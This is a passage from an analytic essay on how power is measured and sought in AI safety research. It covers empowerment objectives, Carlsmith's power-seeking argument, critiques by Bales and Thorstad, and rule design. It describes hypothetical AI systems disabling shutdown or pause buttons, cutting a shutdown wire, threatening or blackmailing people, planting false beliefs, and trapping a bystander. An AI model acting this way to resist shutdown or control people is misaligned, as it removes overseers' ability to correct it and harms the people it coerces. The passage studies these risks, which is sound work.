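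Culp identifies three limits of this approach, which also apply to Dahl's formula. First, the approach loses information about chains of influence. Suppose a manager has an M of 0.8 over the robot and the robot has an M of 0.8 over the worker. If the manager can reach the worker only through the robot, the manager's M over the worker is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A reader can't tell from 0.64 alone which of the two links is weaker, or whether there is a robot at all.

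There is also no principled way to compare power over different kinds of behaviour, as Dahl found with his students and the New Haven police. Finally, the results depend on which actions and agents the researcher includes, as they did when we added silence to the robot's two orders.

### Threats, consent and interests

None of these measures shows why people respond as they do. Suppose a friend tells Jones, truthfully, that he will fail the course unless he reads the book, because the examination is about it. If the warning raises the chance that Jones reads it from 1 to 99 per cent, the friend's M is 0.98, the same as Dahl's for his threat.

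Yet the threat leaves Jones worse off, while the advice leaves him better off. Say that passing after a free holiday is worth 10 points to him, passing after reading the book 6, and failing 0. The threat takes him from an almost certain 10 points down to 6, and the advice takes him from an almost certain 0 up to 6.

One of the definitions Riker compared, by the sociologist Georg Karlsson, does distinguish these cases. Karlsson measured A's power over B by how far A can raise or lower B's reward, assuming B chooses the best response to what A does. If the professor can only decide whether to make the threat, his power over Jones is 10 − 6 = 4. The friend's power is zero, because reading the book is Jones's best choice whether or not the friend speaks. But someone who can decide whether to give Jones a present worth 4 points has as much power over him as the professor does. And the robot would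 have no power over a worker who obeyed its every order if the orders didn't affect his welfare.

Jaques and colleagues argued that influence through messages should benefit the listener. Their listeners were free to ignore messages and learned only from their own rewards, so they had no reason to respond unless it helped them. In 100 experimental settings for each game, agents more open to influence tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, which is evidence that the messages were useful. But the argument doesn't rule out threats, because Jones also does better by giving in to a threat than by ignoring it. Threats were possible in both games, since agents could fine each other 50 points.

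Consent is also missing, and Abizadeh's distinction between assistance and resistance doesn't capture it, because people can assist willingly or unwillingly. Carl the strike-breaker and the bakery owner's friend both come in to bake when the owner asks and stay at home when he doesn't, so M is 1 for both. But on a morning when they would rather stay in bed, the friend would say no and Carl would come anyway. For those mornings alone, M would be 0 for the friend and 1 for Carl. Dahl's formula can therefore show the difference, but only if we know what each of them wants.

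The measures also don't distinguish influence that is good for the people subject to it from influence that is bad for them. Suppose the robot is equally likely to lock or unlock the staff exit at closing time, and the worker goes home if he can. If we count going home as an action, the influence reward is 1 bit whether the robot locks him in or lets him out. The reward that led an agent to open the box could therefore also lead an agent to trap someone.

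*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models some of what is missing. It measures the extent of an AI's power, in Dahl's sense, by comparing how often a person complies with the AI's advice with what would happen by default. It separately tracks whether the set of outcomes the person can guarantee shrinks, which it links to Bachrach and Baratz's idea of keeping options off the agenda. The two are measured separately, so compliance could stay the same while the person's choices narrowed.

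The model leaves out the power to shape what people want, which Lukes added as a form of power in 1974. Asking people what they want distinguished Carl from the friend, but it is little help here because people whose wants have changed may have no complaint. If the robot had persuaded the worker to want whatever it signalled, he would look like a willing helper every morning.

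## AI objectives built on human power

Designers can measure what people can do, rather than what an AI can do or how far it can influence people. They can then build an AI whose objective is to raise this measure of human power or keep it from falling. Designers hope such an AI would use any power it gained to widen people's choices.

### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant usually has to infer what a person wants from what they do, and it can guess wrong. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) instead rewarded an assistant for raising the person's empowerment, the information-theoretic measure. In one simulation, a person was hemmed in by four blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred the person's goal from a list of two, one of them correct, always got the person to the goal, in 2.6 steps on average. When the correct goal was missing from the list,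 the success rate fell to 55 per cent. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the goal, and the person waited next to it, giving no further clues. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time without a list of goals, though it took 4.8 steps on average.

Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult computer game, with a copilot that couldn't see the landing site. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also earned a small bonus for the spread of positions the craft could reach, a rough proxy for empowerment. The copilot with the bonus had learned to steady the craft. But when the bonus was too large, it overrode the player and hovered, because the craft could reach more positions from the air than from the ground.

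Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming assistants. They trained a language model to write only the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer had a real choice. In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this model to a standard assistant. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 31 per cent more often.

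### Counting the goals a person can reach

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes a different measure for the AI to increase, roughly the number of goals a person can achieve. The paper builds this measure in three steps.

They first define a goal as a set of states that someone might want to reach, such as all the states in which the crate is on the left. V(g) is the probability that a person reaches goal g if that is what they want. The AI considers many possible goals and does not estimate which one the person has.

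The second step allows for human limitations. Empowerment and POWER assume the best possible use of every option, but Heitzig and Potham calculate V(g) from a model of how people behave. People in the model act partly from habit and partly by choice, and when they choose, they usually but not always pick the better action. They may also be wrong about what other people will do.

The third step combines the goals into one number, in bits:

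W = log2 Σ V(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is 2 in their experiment. Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has log2 (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log2 (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. A ζ above 1 therefore gives more credit for reliable control over a few outcomes than for weak influence over many. W can even be negative. If a crate goes left or right at random whatever a person does, that person has log2 (2 × 0.25) = −1 bit.

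### From one person to many

An AI that serves a whole population also needs a rule for trading one person's power against another's. Heitzig and Potham's rule gives each moment the score

U = −(Σ 2^(−ξW))^η,

where the sum runs over people. They set ξ to 1. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If one of them drops to 0 bits, that person alone contributes 1, so the total is worse than before however powerful the other becomes. Heitzig and Potham chose ξ partly for this reason, to discourage the AI from taking away anyone's last choice between two options.

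This protection can fail when other people gain enough power. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. The AI can take one person's last bit and still improve the score by raising the other two above 2 bits each. A corollary in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a 2026 follow-up by the same two researchers, shows that, in general, gains to k others can never make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person against gains to eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33.

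The exponent η, which is 1.1 in the experiment, discourages the AI from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another. The AI then adds up U over the future, giving less weight to later moments.

Finally, the AI maximises this total only softly, meaning it usually but not always picks the better action. With the setting from Heitzig and Potham's experiment, if one action has an expected total of −1 and another −2, the AI picks the first 32 times as often. They expect their formula to miss some aspects of power, and an AI that maximised it fully might sacrifice whatever the formula leaves out.

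### What such an AI would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the AI's behaviour in a series of small models. The AI would avoid overwhelming people with options. If someone picks the option they want 95 per cent of the time when there are two, their power would peak at 2.4 bits with about 19 options. With 100 options, they would pick the one they want only 17 per cent of the time, and their power would fall to 1.5 bits. Their empowerment, by contrast, would rise with every option added.

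The AI would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each step of delay brings a 1 per cent loss. By the formula in *A Fair Objective*, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.891 if the AI obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the AI would ask once and then obey.

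The AI would also make binding promises, for instance by labelling its buttons and always doing what the labels say. In the 2025 model, people prepare for the worst action the AI hasn't ruled out, so ruling actions out lets them plan better. The AI is also predicted to usually divide resources equally and follow social norms that help people reach their goals.

Some of the predictions are less welcome. The AI would often disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but not always. In one calculation in *A Fair Objective*, the AI's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, and the AI keeps the pause button working only if the chance that the person uses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. The AI might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them coordinate. It might gain more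 power than it gives people, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power. However, this means total human power as measured by the formula, which could be wrong about exactly these cases.

The only evidence so far that an AI can learn to pursue the objective comes from a small grid in which a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the space. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham claim only that such objectives "might be" safer than the usual kind, and they call for independent attempts to find faults. One risk they name is wishful thinking, where an AI whose model of the world exaggerates what people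 can do gives itself a high score even though people have little power.

### The bystander in the corridor

Heitzig and Potham's experiment included only one person, like most experiments on this kind of assistance. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a second. Its assistant learned to increase the options of one simulated person, the user, while a bystander moved around the same grid. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal square, and they could stand on it together, so they were not competing.

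In the first of four example grids, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a corridor, where the box trapped the bystander. It could have helped the user just as much by moving aside. In the fourth, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four time steps, and learned to do this more and more often. Yang and colleagues tried four objectives: an estimate of empowerment, the proxy that Du and colleagues used, and two measures of how many states the user could reach. With each objective, the assistant reduced the bystander's power in all four grids.

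Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first grid with the key and the goal in different places. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. This 96 per cent rate can't be generalised to other settings, because they designed the grid with a bottleneck and started the user off trapped in a corner, and all 110 versions kept the same walls, boxes and starting positions. Since the assistant couldn't see anyone's goal, moving the goal gave it little reason to act differently. The four exceptions all had the goal in the corridor, where it stopped the assistant from pushing the box across. The study does show that this harm can occur even when the two people's goals don't conflict.

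One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward than before. Heitzig and Potham's rule would also count the bystander, and would give more weight to whoever had less power. Someone would still have to decide how much help the user should give up.

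The freezing is a clear case of power-over. The assistant learned to control one person because that increased another person's power to act, even though nobody rewarded it for controlling anyone.

### Testing the measures on a threat

Both empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's W measure human power-to when applied to people. Suppose a manager takes the robot's place in the crate example and is equally likely to want the crate on the left or on the right. The manager's W is log2 (0.81 + 0.81) = 0.70 bits, whether the manager uses a conveyor that works nine times in ten or a worker who obeys nine times in ten.

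Counting the worker's own power doesn't distinguish the two cases. If he follows orders regardless of what he wants, the crate is equally likely to end up on either side, so he has −1 bit. He also has −1 bit if he stands by while the conveyor moves the crate. *A Fair Objective* acknowledges that it didn't investigate people's ability to influence other people's power.

Coercion is a harder test, because a threat can control someone without removing any of his options. Suppose the worker can put a crate on the left or the right, and it always ends up where he intends. He has two distinguishable outcomes, or 1 bit of empowerment. The manager then threatens to dock a day's pay if the crate goes right. The outcomes are now left with full pay and right with less, which are still distinguishable, so the worker still has 1 bit. With independent uniform rewards, his average attainable value is also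 2/3 both before and after the threat. This average is calculated as if he were as likely to want to lose a day's pay as to avoid losing it.

What W does depends on how the AI expects the worker to react. The table assumes two possible goals, "crate left" and "crate right":

| The worker's situation | Empowerment | Average attainable value | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 1 bit | 0.667 | 1 bit |
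| Threatened, but ignores the threat | 1 bit | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| Threatened, and gives in half the time when he wants "right" | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0.32 bits |
| Threatened, and always gives in | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0 bits |
| Not threatened, but always goes left out of habit | 1 bit | 0.667 | 0 bits |
| Not threatened, but a wall blocks the right side | 0 bits | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Unlike the other two measures, W can therefore register a threat that works, but only if the AI's model includes people's obedience. In Heitzig and Potham's equations, obedience would have to be modeled as a habit, because people making choices are assumed to care only about reaching their current goal. A worker who wanted the crate on the right would therefore accept the loss of pay.

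The objective gives the worker some protection against the AI itself if the AI's model of him is right. The AI uses the same model to predict what he will do and to measure his power, so it cannot expect a threat to work and also count it as harmless. If the AI wrongly predicts that he would ignore threats, it has no reason to make any, but it will also overlook the manager's threats. Even with a correct model, the AI could threaten him if doing so gave enough power to other people.

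We could try to include the punishment in the goals instead. Suppose the possible goals are "left", "right", "left with full pay" and "right with full pay", and the worker pursues whichever goal he has despite the threat. Without the threat he can reach all four, which gives 2 bits. With it he can reach only three, which gives 1.58 bits. But if we also add "left with pay docked" and "right with pay docked", he can reach four goals with or without the threat. For the threat to count as a loss, somebody has to decide that people don't want to lose pay. That is an easy judgement, but this approach was meant to avoid judgements about what people value.

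### Whether people want options

The main argument for these objectives is that an AI can pursue them without learning anyone's values. Heitzig and Potham point out that people's goals change and nobody can identify them with certainty from behaviour. An AI that acts on a wrong guess about those goals may block what a person wanted.

Another advantage is that the AI has little to gain by changing what people want. If it persuaded the worker to want every crate on the left, an AI with the objective of satisfying his wishes would succeed whenever the crates went left. His W would stay the same, because it depends on what he could achieve under each possible goal, whichever one he has. But for the same reason, W doesn't measure any harm done by the persuasion itself.

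The approach still requires a list of possible goals, and *A Fair Objective* warns that the list can distort the result because some goals have many more variations than others. It suggests treating every state as a goal instead. That removes the need to choose, but it brings back the problem of the prisoner's ten light switches, which would again count for 10 bits.

The most serious objection is that people want more than options. They keep options open partly so that they can eventually choose one and give up the rest, as when someone spends their savings on a house or promises to marry. The hovering copilot prevented this kind of choice. One reply is that the copilot looked only a short way ahead. A craft with limited fuel has to land eventually, so an assistant that looked further ahead would help it land. But such an assistant would also favour saving money over ever spending it.

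Heitzig and Potham's metric handles this case better because it counts landing as a goal, so a pilot whose copilot never lets the craft land has less power. Their AI would therefore eventually obey an irreversible order, but it would delay longer the more weight it gives to the future.

It would still treat the goal a person has as no more important than any other goal they might have had. Du and colleagues found that inferring the goal works better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct, and they suggest combining the two methods. *A Fair Objective* describes one way to combine them, giving more weight to goals the person seems to have. The AI would then have to learn about people's values, but a wrong guess would do less damage because the AI would also keep other possibilities open.

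People may also prefer to have less power in some situations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with the AI model Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The study suggests that ratings may capture only short-term preferences, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. An AI that protected people's power would be right to disappoint them at the time if they later regretted deferring, but otherwise it would be keeping their options open by overriding a considered choice.

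## Whether an AI's power to act leads to power over humans

Few AI systems are likely to have human power as their objective. Many people who write about AI risk worry that systems with other goals might seek power, because it helps with almost any goal, and leave people with less of it. POWER and Tarsney's ranking formalise the power such systems would seek, but both concern the power to act. A further argument would have to show that people would lose power, or that AI systems would gain power over them.

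### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the worry as six premises about the years up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use these systems.
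3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage between them.
5. This will grow until they have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

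Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

In a footnote, Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives", which is power-to, and refers to Turner and colleagues for a formal version. But in his abstract, he summarises the fourth premise as the claim that the systems will "seek power over humans". An AI that secretly copied itself onto unguarded computers would fit the longer wording of the premise without controlling anybody. His examples of power-seeking include both kinds. In some, systems make backup copies or acquire computing resources, and in others they get people to do things for them or manipulate politics.

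### Bales's charge of equivocation

Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain a great deal of power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. He considers a simple argument that they would:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another loses it.
3. So AI systems will disempower others, probably including people.

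The first premise rests on the idea that power helps with most goals, so it is about power-to. But the second premise is false of power-to. For example, if a researcher finds a cure for cancer and gets rich, she can do more than before, and so can the patients who recover.

The second premise holds for domination, Bales's word for illegitimate power over someone, because domination requires a victim. But the first premise gives no reason to think that AI systems will dominate anyone. The argument seems to work only because it equivocates, using "power" in a different sense in each premise.

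The word "illegitimate" matters because power-over doesn't always disempower people. Bales borrows Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and which positions they play. The coach has power over the team, but the players consent to it, and the coach uses it to improve their skills and further their careers. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks it plausibly matters whether the powerful party could use its power against the interests of the people subject to it, or without regard to those interests.

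Carlsmith says that the link between goals and power-seeking is an empirical claim, makes the disempowerment of humanity a separate premise, and warns that getting from seeking power to having it is "non-trivial", so he doesn't make the simple argument. Bales's criticism applies to readers who move directly from the fourth premise to the fifth because both seem to be about power.

### Three ways to lose power

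People could lose power to AI systems in three ways, according to Bales. The examples of blackmail and farmland in this table are simple illustrations, and the last example is his own:

| Form of disempowerment | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over people | A system blackmails a worker into following its orders |
| Incapacitation | People can no longer build flourishing lives | A system takes the farmland that feeds a town |
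| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops | AI systems settle the galaxy and leave people the Earth |

Only domination involves power-over. In the galaxy example, people might live well and take orders from no one, yet have no say in most of what civilisation becomes. Bales acknowledges that some would not call this disempowerment.

Measures of what each person can do, such as Heitzig and Potham's, could easily miss disenfranchisement. Hardly anyone can change the course of civilisation alone, so each person's score might barely fall if humanity as a whole lost its influence.

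Domination is a dispositional property, so one party can dominate another without exercising its power. Bales thinks AI systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense if they ran armies and economies and didn't care about human interests. He therefore focuses on whether they would use that power.

### Controlling people as a means

An AI system that aims only for power to act may also have reasons to seek power over people. People can do useful work for it, and they can also switch it off or build a rival. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and coercion as ways a system might get people to work for it.

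Whether paying people amounts to domination depends on what makes power legitimate. On one view, which Allen discusses and Bales prefers, power over someone is domination unless its holder uses it for that person's benefit. An AI that hires people only to further its own goals would then dominate them, however well it pays. A less strict view requires only that the person benefits, so a well-paid worker may not be dominated.

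Both motives for controlling people depend on how capable the system is. A weak system can't control anyone, and a very strong one may have no reason to, if it can do every job better than people can and has nothing to fear from them. Bales calls the range in between, where a system can control people and still has a reason to, the Goldilocks zone. In the crate example, a robot able to get a conveyor that never failed would no longer need the worker to carry crates, but it might still want to stop him from unplugging it.

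If AI capabilities grow gradually, some systems will presumably pass through a range where they can control people and still need or fear them. But Bales also takes seriously the possibility that this range doesn't exist, because any system able to control people might already be too capable to need or fear them. A system might also control people for a while and then leave them alone.

Even a system in the zone might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. Countries often benefit from each other's labour through trade, because war is expensive and either side may lose. Trade can also make the other side less of a threat by giving it something to lose. People would probably fight back against an AI that used force, with the help of any AI systems they still controlled, and might find allies among the AI's rivals.

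Suppose that forcing a factory's staff to work would be worth 100 to a system, and hiring them would be worth 70 after wages. If a failed attempt at force would lead to permanent shutdown, worth 0, force is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 70 per cent. Carlsmith makes a related point in a 2024 essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. He writes that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over the world very easily. Without that assumption, a system deciding whether to seek power faces much more complicated trade-offs. In a reply to Carlsmith, Matthew Barnett said he worries less than others do, partly because of the drawbacks of a violent takeover.

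Trade can give one side power over the other too. Bales mentions critics who accuse the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road lending of working this way. An AI that employed most of a town could probably get its way there without threatening anyone. But anyone who makes the argument this way has to explain why the economic relationship would disempower people, which is harder than explaining why force would.

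### Losing power without taking orders

AI systems could also disempower people without controlling them. A system could do this by acquiring power-to in a way that leaves less for others. Bales contrasts a company that develops a new mining technology, which may leave more for everyone, with a thief or someone who uses up the easily reached deposits. A system could also disempower people by using the power it already has. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever plants trees or poisons forests decides what later generations will be able to do.

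How much people lose depends largely on the system's goals. A narrowly scoped goal is limited in time and scale, such as advising within the next minute on whether to buy a particular share. A broadly scoped goal might be to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how.

Suppose a region generates 100 megawatts of electricity and its residents need 60. A system whose task takes 30 megawatts leaves them enough. A system whose goal is always better served by more electricity would take all 100 if it could. Bales notes that many modest systems could also do harm together, and compares them to a plague of locusts. Two systems that used 30 megawatts each would leave the residents 20 short. If the systems built their own power stations, both they and the residents could have enough electricity.

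The residents could lose their electricity whether or not they were useful or dangerous to the system, so this route doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described its extreme form, in which an AI might neither hate nor love you but could use your atoms for something else. Bales thinks this rests on disputable assumptions, including that an AI's goals would be that broad.

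Chimpanzees are a less extreme example. Carlsmith points out that no single person or institution rules the world, but chimpanzees are disempowered relative to humans. He argues from this that many competing AI systems could disempower humanity as surely as one dominant system could. The example also shows that disempowerment may involve little power-over, since people clear forests for their own purposes and hardly ever need a chimpanzee to do anything.

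### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad doubts that the arguments show that AI systems would seek enough power to cause a catastrophe. Even if power helps with most goals, most agents might not pursue it, and those that do might not pursue enough to disempower humanity. He says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

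The best-known formal support for the worry is Turner and colleagues' theorem about options and POWER. Thorstad objects that an agent gains power in their sense whenever it becomes better able to achieve its goals, whether those are to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. He adds that this sense of power matches none of the three that Bales distinguishes.

Thorstad thinks Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown doesn't fill the gap. If an AI is already trying to disempower people, a tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why they couldn't simply turn it off, but it doesn't explain why the AI would try to disempower them.

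He also questions the result itself with an example he calls Dreamland. In it, engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is large enough to contain a copy of every option available elsewhere, the same theorem implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most goals. Engineers could then make agents safe just by adding Dreamland. This may seem absurd because any sensible agent would regard the sheep-counting states as much the same. If so, counting states is also a poor guide to how agents would treat shutdown.

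Thorstad is right that the theorem cannot show that AI systems will want power over people. But a benevolent goal doesn't guarantee that a system leaves people in control. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments on them. Unlike Bales's researcher, it pursues the cure by taking power from people.

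Thorstad replies that modern systems don't take instructions so literally. When he suggested Russell's plan to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model could recognise what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a goal of its own, especially if people were trying to stop it.

### Scarce resources and the off-switch

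The best reply to Bales and Thorstad is that circumstances can link power to act with power over people, even though the definitions don't. Tarsney suggests that when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, one can get its way only if the others can't stop it. Scarce resources and the possibility of shutdown both create such conflicts.

Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight. They had no direct use for the ramps, but learned to lock them away because the seekers could use them to get past the hiders' defences. The hiders protected their own power to act by reducing the other team's. But the game set the teams against each other, and nobody was training the agents to leave the ramps alone, so the experiment doesn't show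 how often AI systems would conflict with people.

Shutdown can be added to the crate example. Suppose the robot uses the conveyor, and a manager switches the robot off half the time before it can signal, whatever its goal is. The crate is then equally likely to go left or right. The robot's POWER is

0.5 × 0.633 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.567.

If the robot cuts the wire to the switch, its POWER rises to 0.633. This ends the manager's power over the robot without giving the robot any power over him. If the robot instead threatens him so that he never presses the switch, its POWER also rises to 0.633, but it gains power over him as well. The prospect of shutdown therefore gives the robot a reason to escape human control, but a reason to control people only if that is the easier or more reliable way to escape. For example, if engineers could repair the switch within an hour, the robot would have more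 reason to threaten the manager than to cut the wire.

Whether an AI's power to act leads to power over humans also depends on whether its goals conflict with theirs. If the manager pressed the switch only when he and the robot wanted the crate on different sides, a robot that shared his goal would gain nothing by cutting the wire or threatening him.

Bales concludes that the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are far more capable than people, have very broad goals and pursue power without limit. He considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and is sceptical of a takeover. The reply from scarcity and shutdown relies on weaker assumptions, since even a modest conflict can give a system some reason to weaken the people in its way. But people stand to lose less when the system is weaker and its goal is narrower.

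Giving an AI the same goals as its owner would remove the conflict between them, but not the owner's conflicts with everyone else. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that people who controlled an artificial general intelligence that did what they wanted would hold an unparalleled concentration of power. The AI's power to act would give its owners power over other people even if the AI had no aims of its own against anybody.

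## Whether safety rules should limit what AI can do or its control over people

Governments and companies can write three kinds of rules to prevent these outcomes. The first limits an AI system's power to act, whatever it would use that power for. The second limits its power over people. The third protects people's own power to act and lets the system do anything that doesn't reduce that power.

### What each target requires and costs

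Limits on power to act are the easiest to write and check. A company can cap an AI agent's payments at £1,000, deny it internet access, or let it read a database but not change it. An engineer can test all of these limits without knowing anything about the people the agent might affect. Attainable utility preservation restricts an agent's power to act with a penalty instead of a fixed limit.

These limits also sacrifice the most benefits, because almost everything useful an AI could do requires power to act. An agent that can't order laboratory supplies won't order dangerous ones, but it can't run experiments either. Limits on resources also fail to prevent harms that require few resources, such as the robot's blackmail of the warehouse worker, which required only one photograph.

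In principle, limits on an AI's power over people restrict less useful work than limits on what it can do, since an AI can design a bridge or a drug without controlling anybody. But a lot of useful work requires influencing people. A good tutor has to affect pupils, and Allen's honourable basketball coach has plenty of power over the team. A sensible rule would therefore forbid only illegitimate power over people, and somebody has to decide what counts as illegitimate. They also have to know who the people are and what those people would otherwise have done, which an engineer testing a payment cap doesn't need to know. Even a well-written rule of this kind doesn't cover harm to people the AI doesn't control.

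Protecting people's own power is the most direct way to prevent disempowerment, and it permits any project that leaves everyone able to do more, but that power is difficult to measure. Heitzig and Potham designed their measure so that an AI could calculate it mostly from the structure of its environment, meaning which actions lead to which states. They contrast this with approaches based on freedoms, which require a list of fundamental capabilities that is hard to compile. Their AI still needs information about people's habits, social norms and expectations of each other, which is harder to infer from that structure.

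A rule must also specify how much each person's power counts. Heitzig and Potham adopt the Pigou–Dalton principle from welfare economics, which favours distributing power more equally. In their formula, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit of power contribute 2⁻³ + 2⁻¹ = 0.625 to a sum that the AI tries to keep low, while two people with 2 bits each contribute only 0.5. A regulator might prefer a simple floor, such as a rule that nobody may lose their last choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham also protect that last choice, and they relate this to the idea of minimal individual rights. A floor is easier to enforce than a total, because an inspector only has to find one person who has fallen below it. It is also more realistic than forbidding every loss of power, since a new shop that takes customers from a competitor leaves the competitor's owner with fewer options.

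### Four test cases

Suppose we want rules that let an AI build a power station that benefits everyone, but stop it from collecting compromising information about officials or buying up the farmland that feeds a town. We also want to let it persuade voters honestly but not deceive them.

In the power station case, the AI sells cheap electricity, and the town can still buy from its old suppliers. A strict limit on the AI's power to act would stop the project, because the AI gains money and electricity. The other two targets would allow the project. If the old suppliers closed and the AI could cut off the town, it would also gain power over the residents. A limit on power over people should then apply.

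In the second case, the AI obtains messages that would end an official's career. The official would have approved the AI's building plans with probability 0.2, and a threat to publish the messages would raise this to 0.9. By Dahl's formula, the AI has a power of 0.7 over the official from the day it gets the messages, even if it never mentions them. A cap on money or computing power would not prevent this, because a few messages take up almost none of either. A broader measure of power to act might include the gain, but it would give the messages the same score as a harmless gain of the same size, as with the blackmailed worker and the repaired conveyor. A measure of the official's own power may not change, because the official can still approve or refuse.

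In the farmland case, the AI buys nine of a town's ten farms from willing sellers and covers them with solar panels. Each purchase gets a farmer to do something he would not otherwise have done, but a rule against that would forbid trade. The people who lose most are the other residents, who sold nothing and were not told to do anything. A rule protecting their power to act would help if it covered the combined effect of the purchases. If each purchase raises food prices by 4 per cent, all nine together raise them by 42 per cent. A rule that permitted any single purchase with an effect below 5 per cent would allow all nine.

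In the last case, a town of 1,000 voters is about to reject a proposal by 520 votes to 480. The AI persuades 30 opponents to change their minds, and the proposal passes by 510 to 490. Every voter could still have voted either way, so a measure of each person's options shows no loss. A limit on power over people counts the AI's influence, but a newspaper that persuaded the same 30 people by reporting a real scandal would have had the same influence. Bales notes that AI systems might steer civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. He doesn't class this as disenfranchisement, but thinks it raises similar issues.

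| What the AI does | Limit its power to act | Limit its power over people | Protect people's own power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a power station that benefits everyone | Wrongly stops it, because the AI gains resources | Allows it, because nobody has to obey the AI | Allows it, because people can do more |
| Gains compromising information about officials | Probably misses it, because messages need few resources | Stops it, if the rule covers unused power | Misses it, at least until the AI makes a threat |
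| Buys up farmland | Stops it, if the limit covers land | Misses it, because the residents who lose take no orders | Stops it, if the rule adds up the purchases |
| Persuades voters | Restricts honest and dishonest persuasion alike, or neither | Restricts both alike, unless the rule defines legitimate influence | Misses both, because everyone can still vote either way |

No single target leads to the right answer in all four cases. Limiting AI's power over people while also protecting people's own power does so in the first three. The voter case is harder because the right answer depends on whether the AI reasoned with the voters or deceived them. Distinguishing the two under any of the three targets requires a further judgement about what makes influence legitimate.

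### Whether unused power over people is already a wrong

The AI with the compromising messages hasn't threatened anyone. Republican political philosophy, a tradition unconnected with the American party, has a definite view on whether it has already wronged the officials. Its best-known modern defender, Philip Pettit, holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if the powerful party can choose whether to interfere without having to consider the interests of the people affected. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is therefore still unfree, because the master could start giving orders tomorrow.

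As Bales notes, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that people should want to avoid this kind of domination by AI even if the AI never exercises its power. He is arguing against the hope that people will be safe if they can make a superintelligent AI friendly. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow replies that people would still be pets even if their owners were kind. They would depend on the AI's goodwill, have a reason to flatter it, and find it hard to plan without worrying how it might react. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence.

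One objection is that designers might guarantee that the AI would never want to act against people. Sparrow answers that the AI could still act against them if it wanted to, so people would remain subject to its will. They would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, perhaps because it was designed so that it could never want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. Making its motives unchangeable would also be dangerous if its idea of people's interests were slightly wrong.

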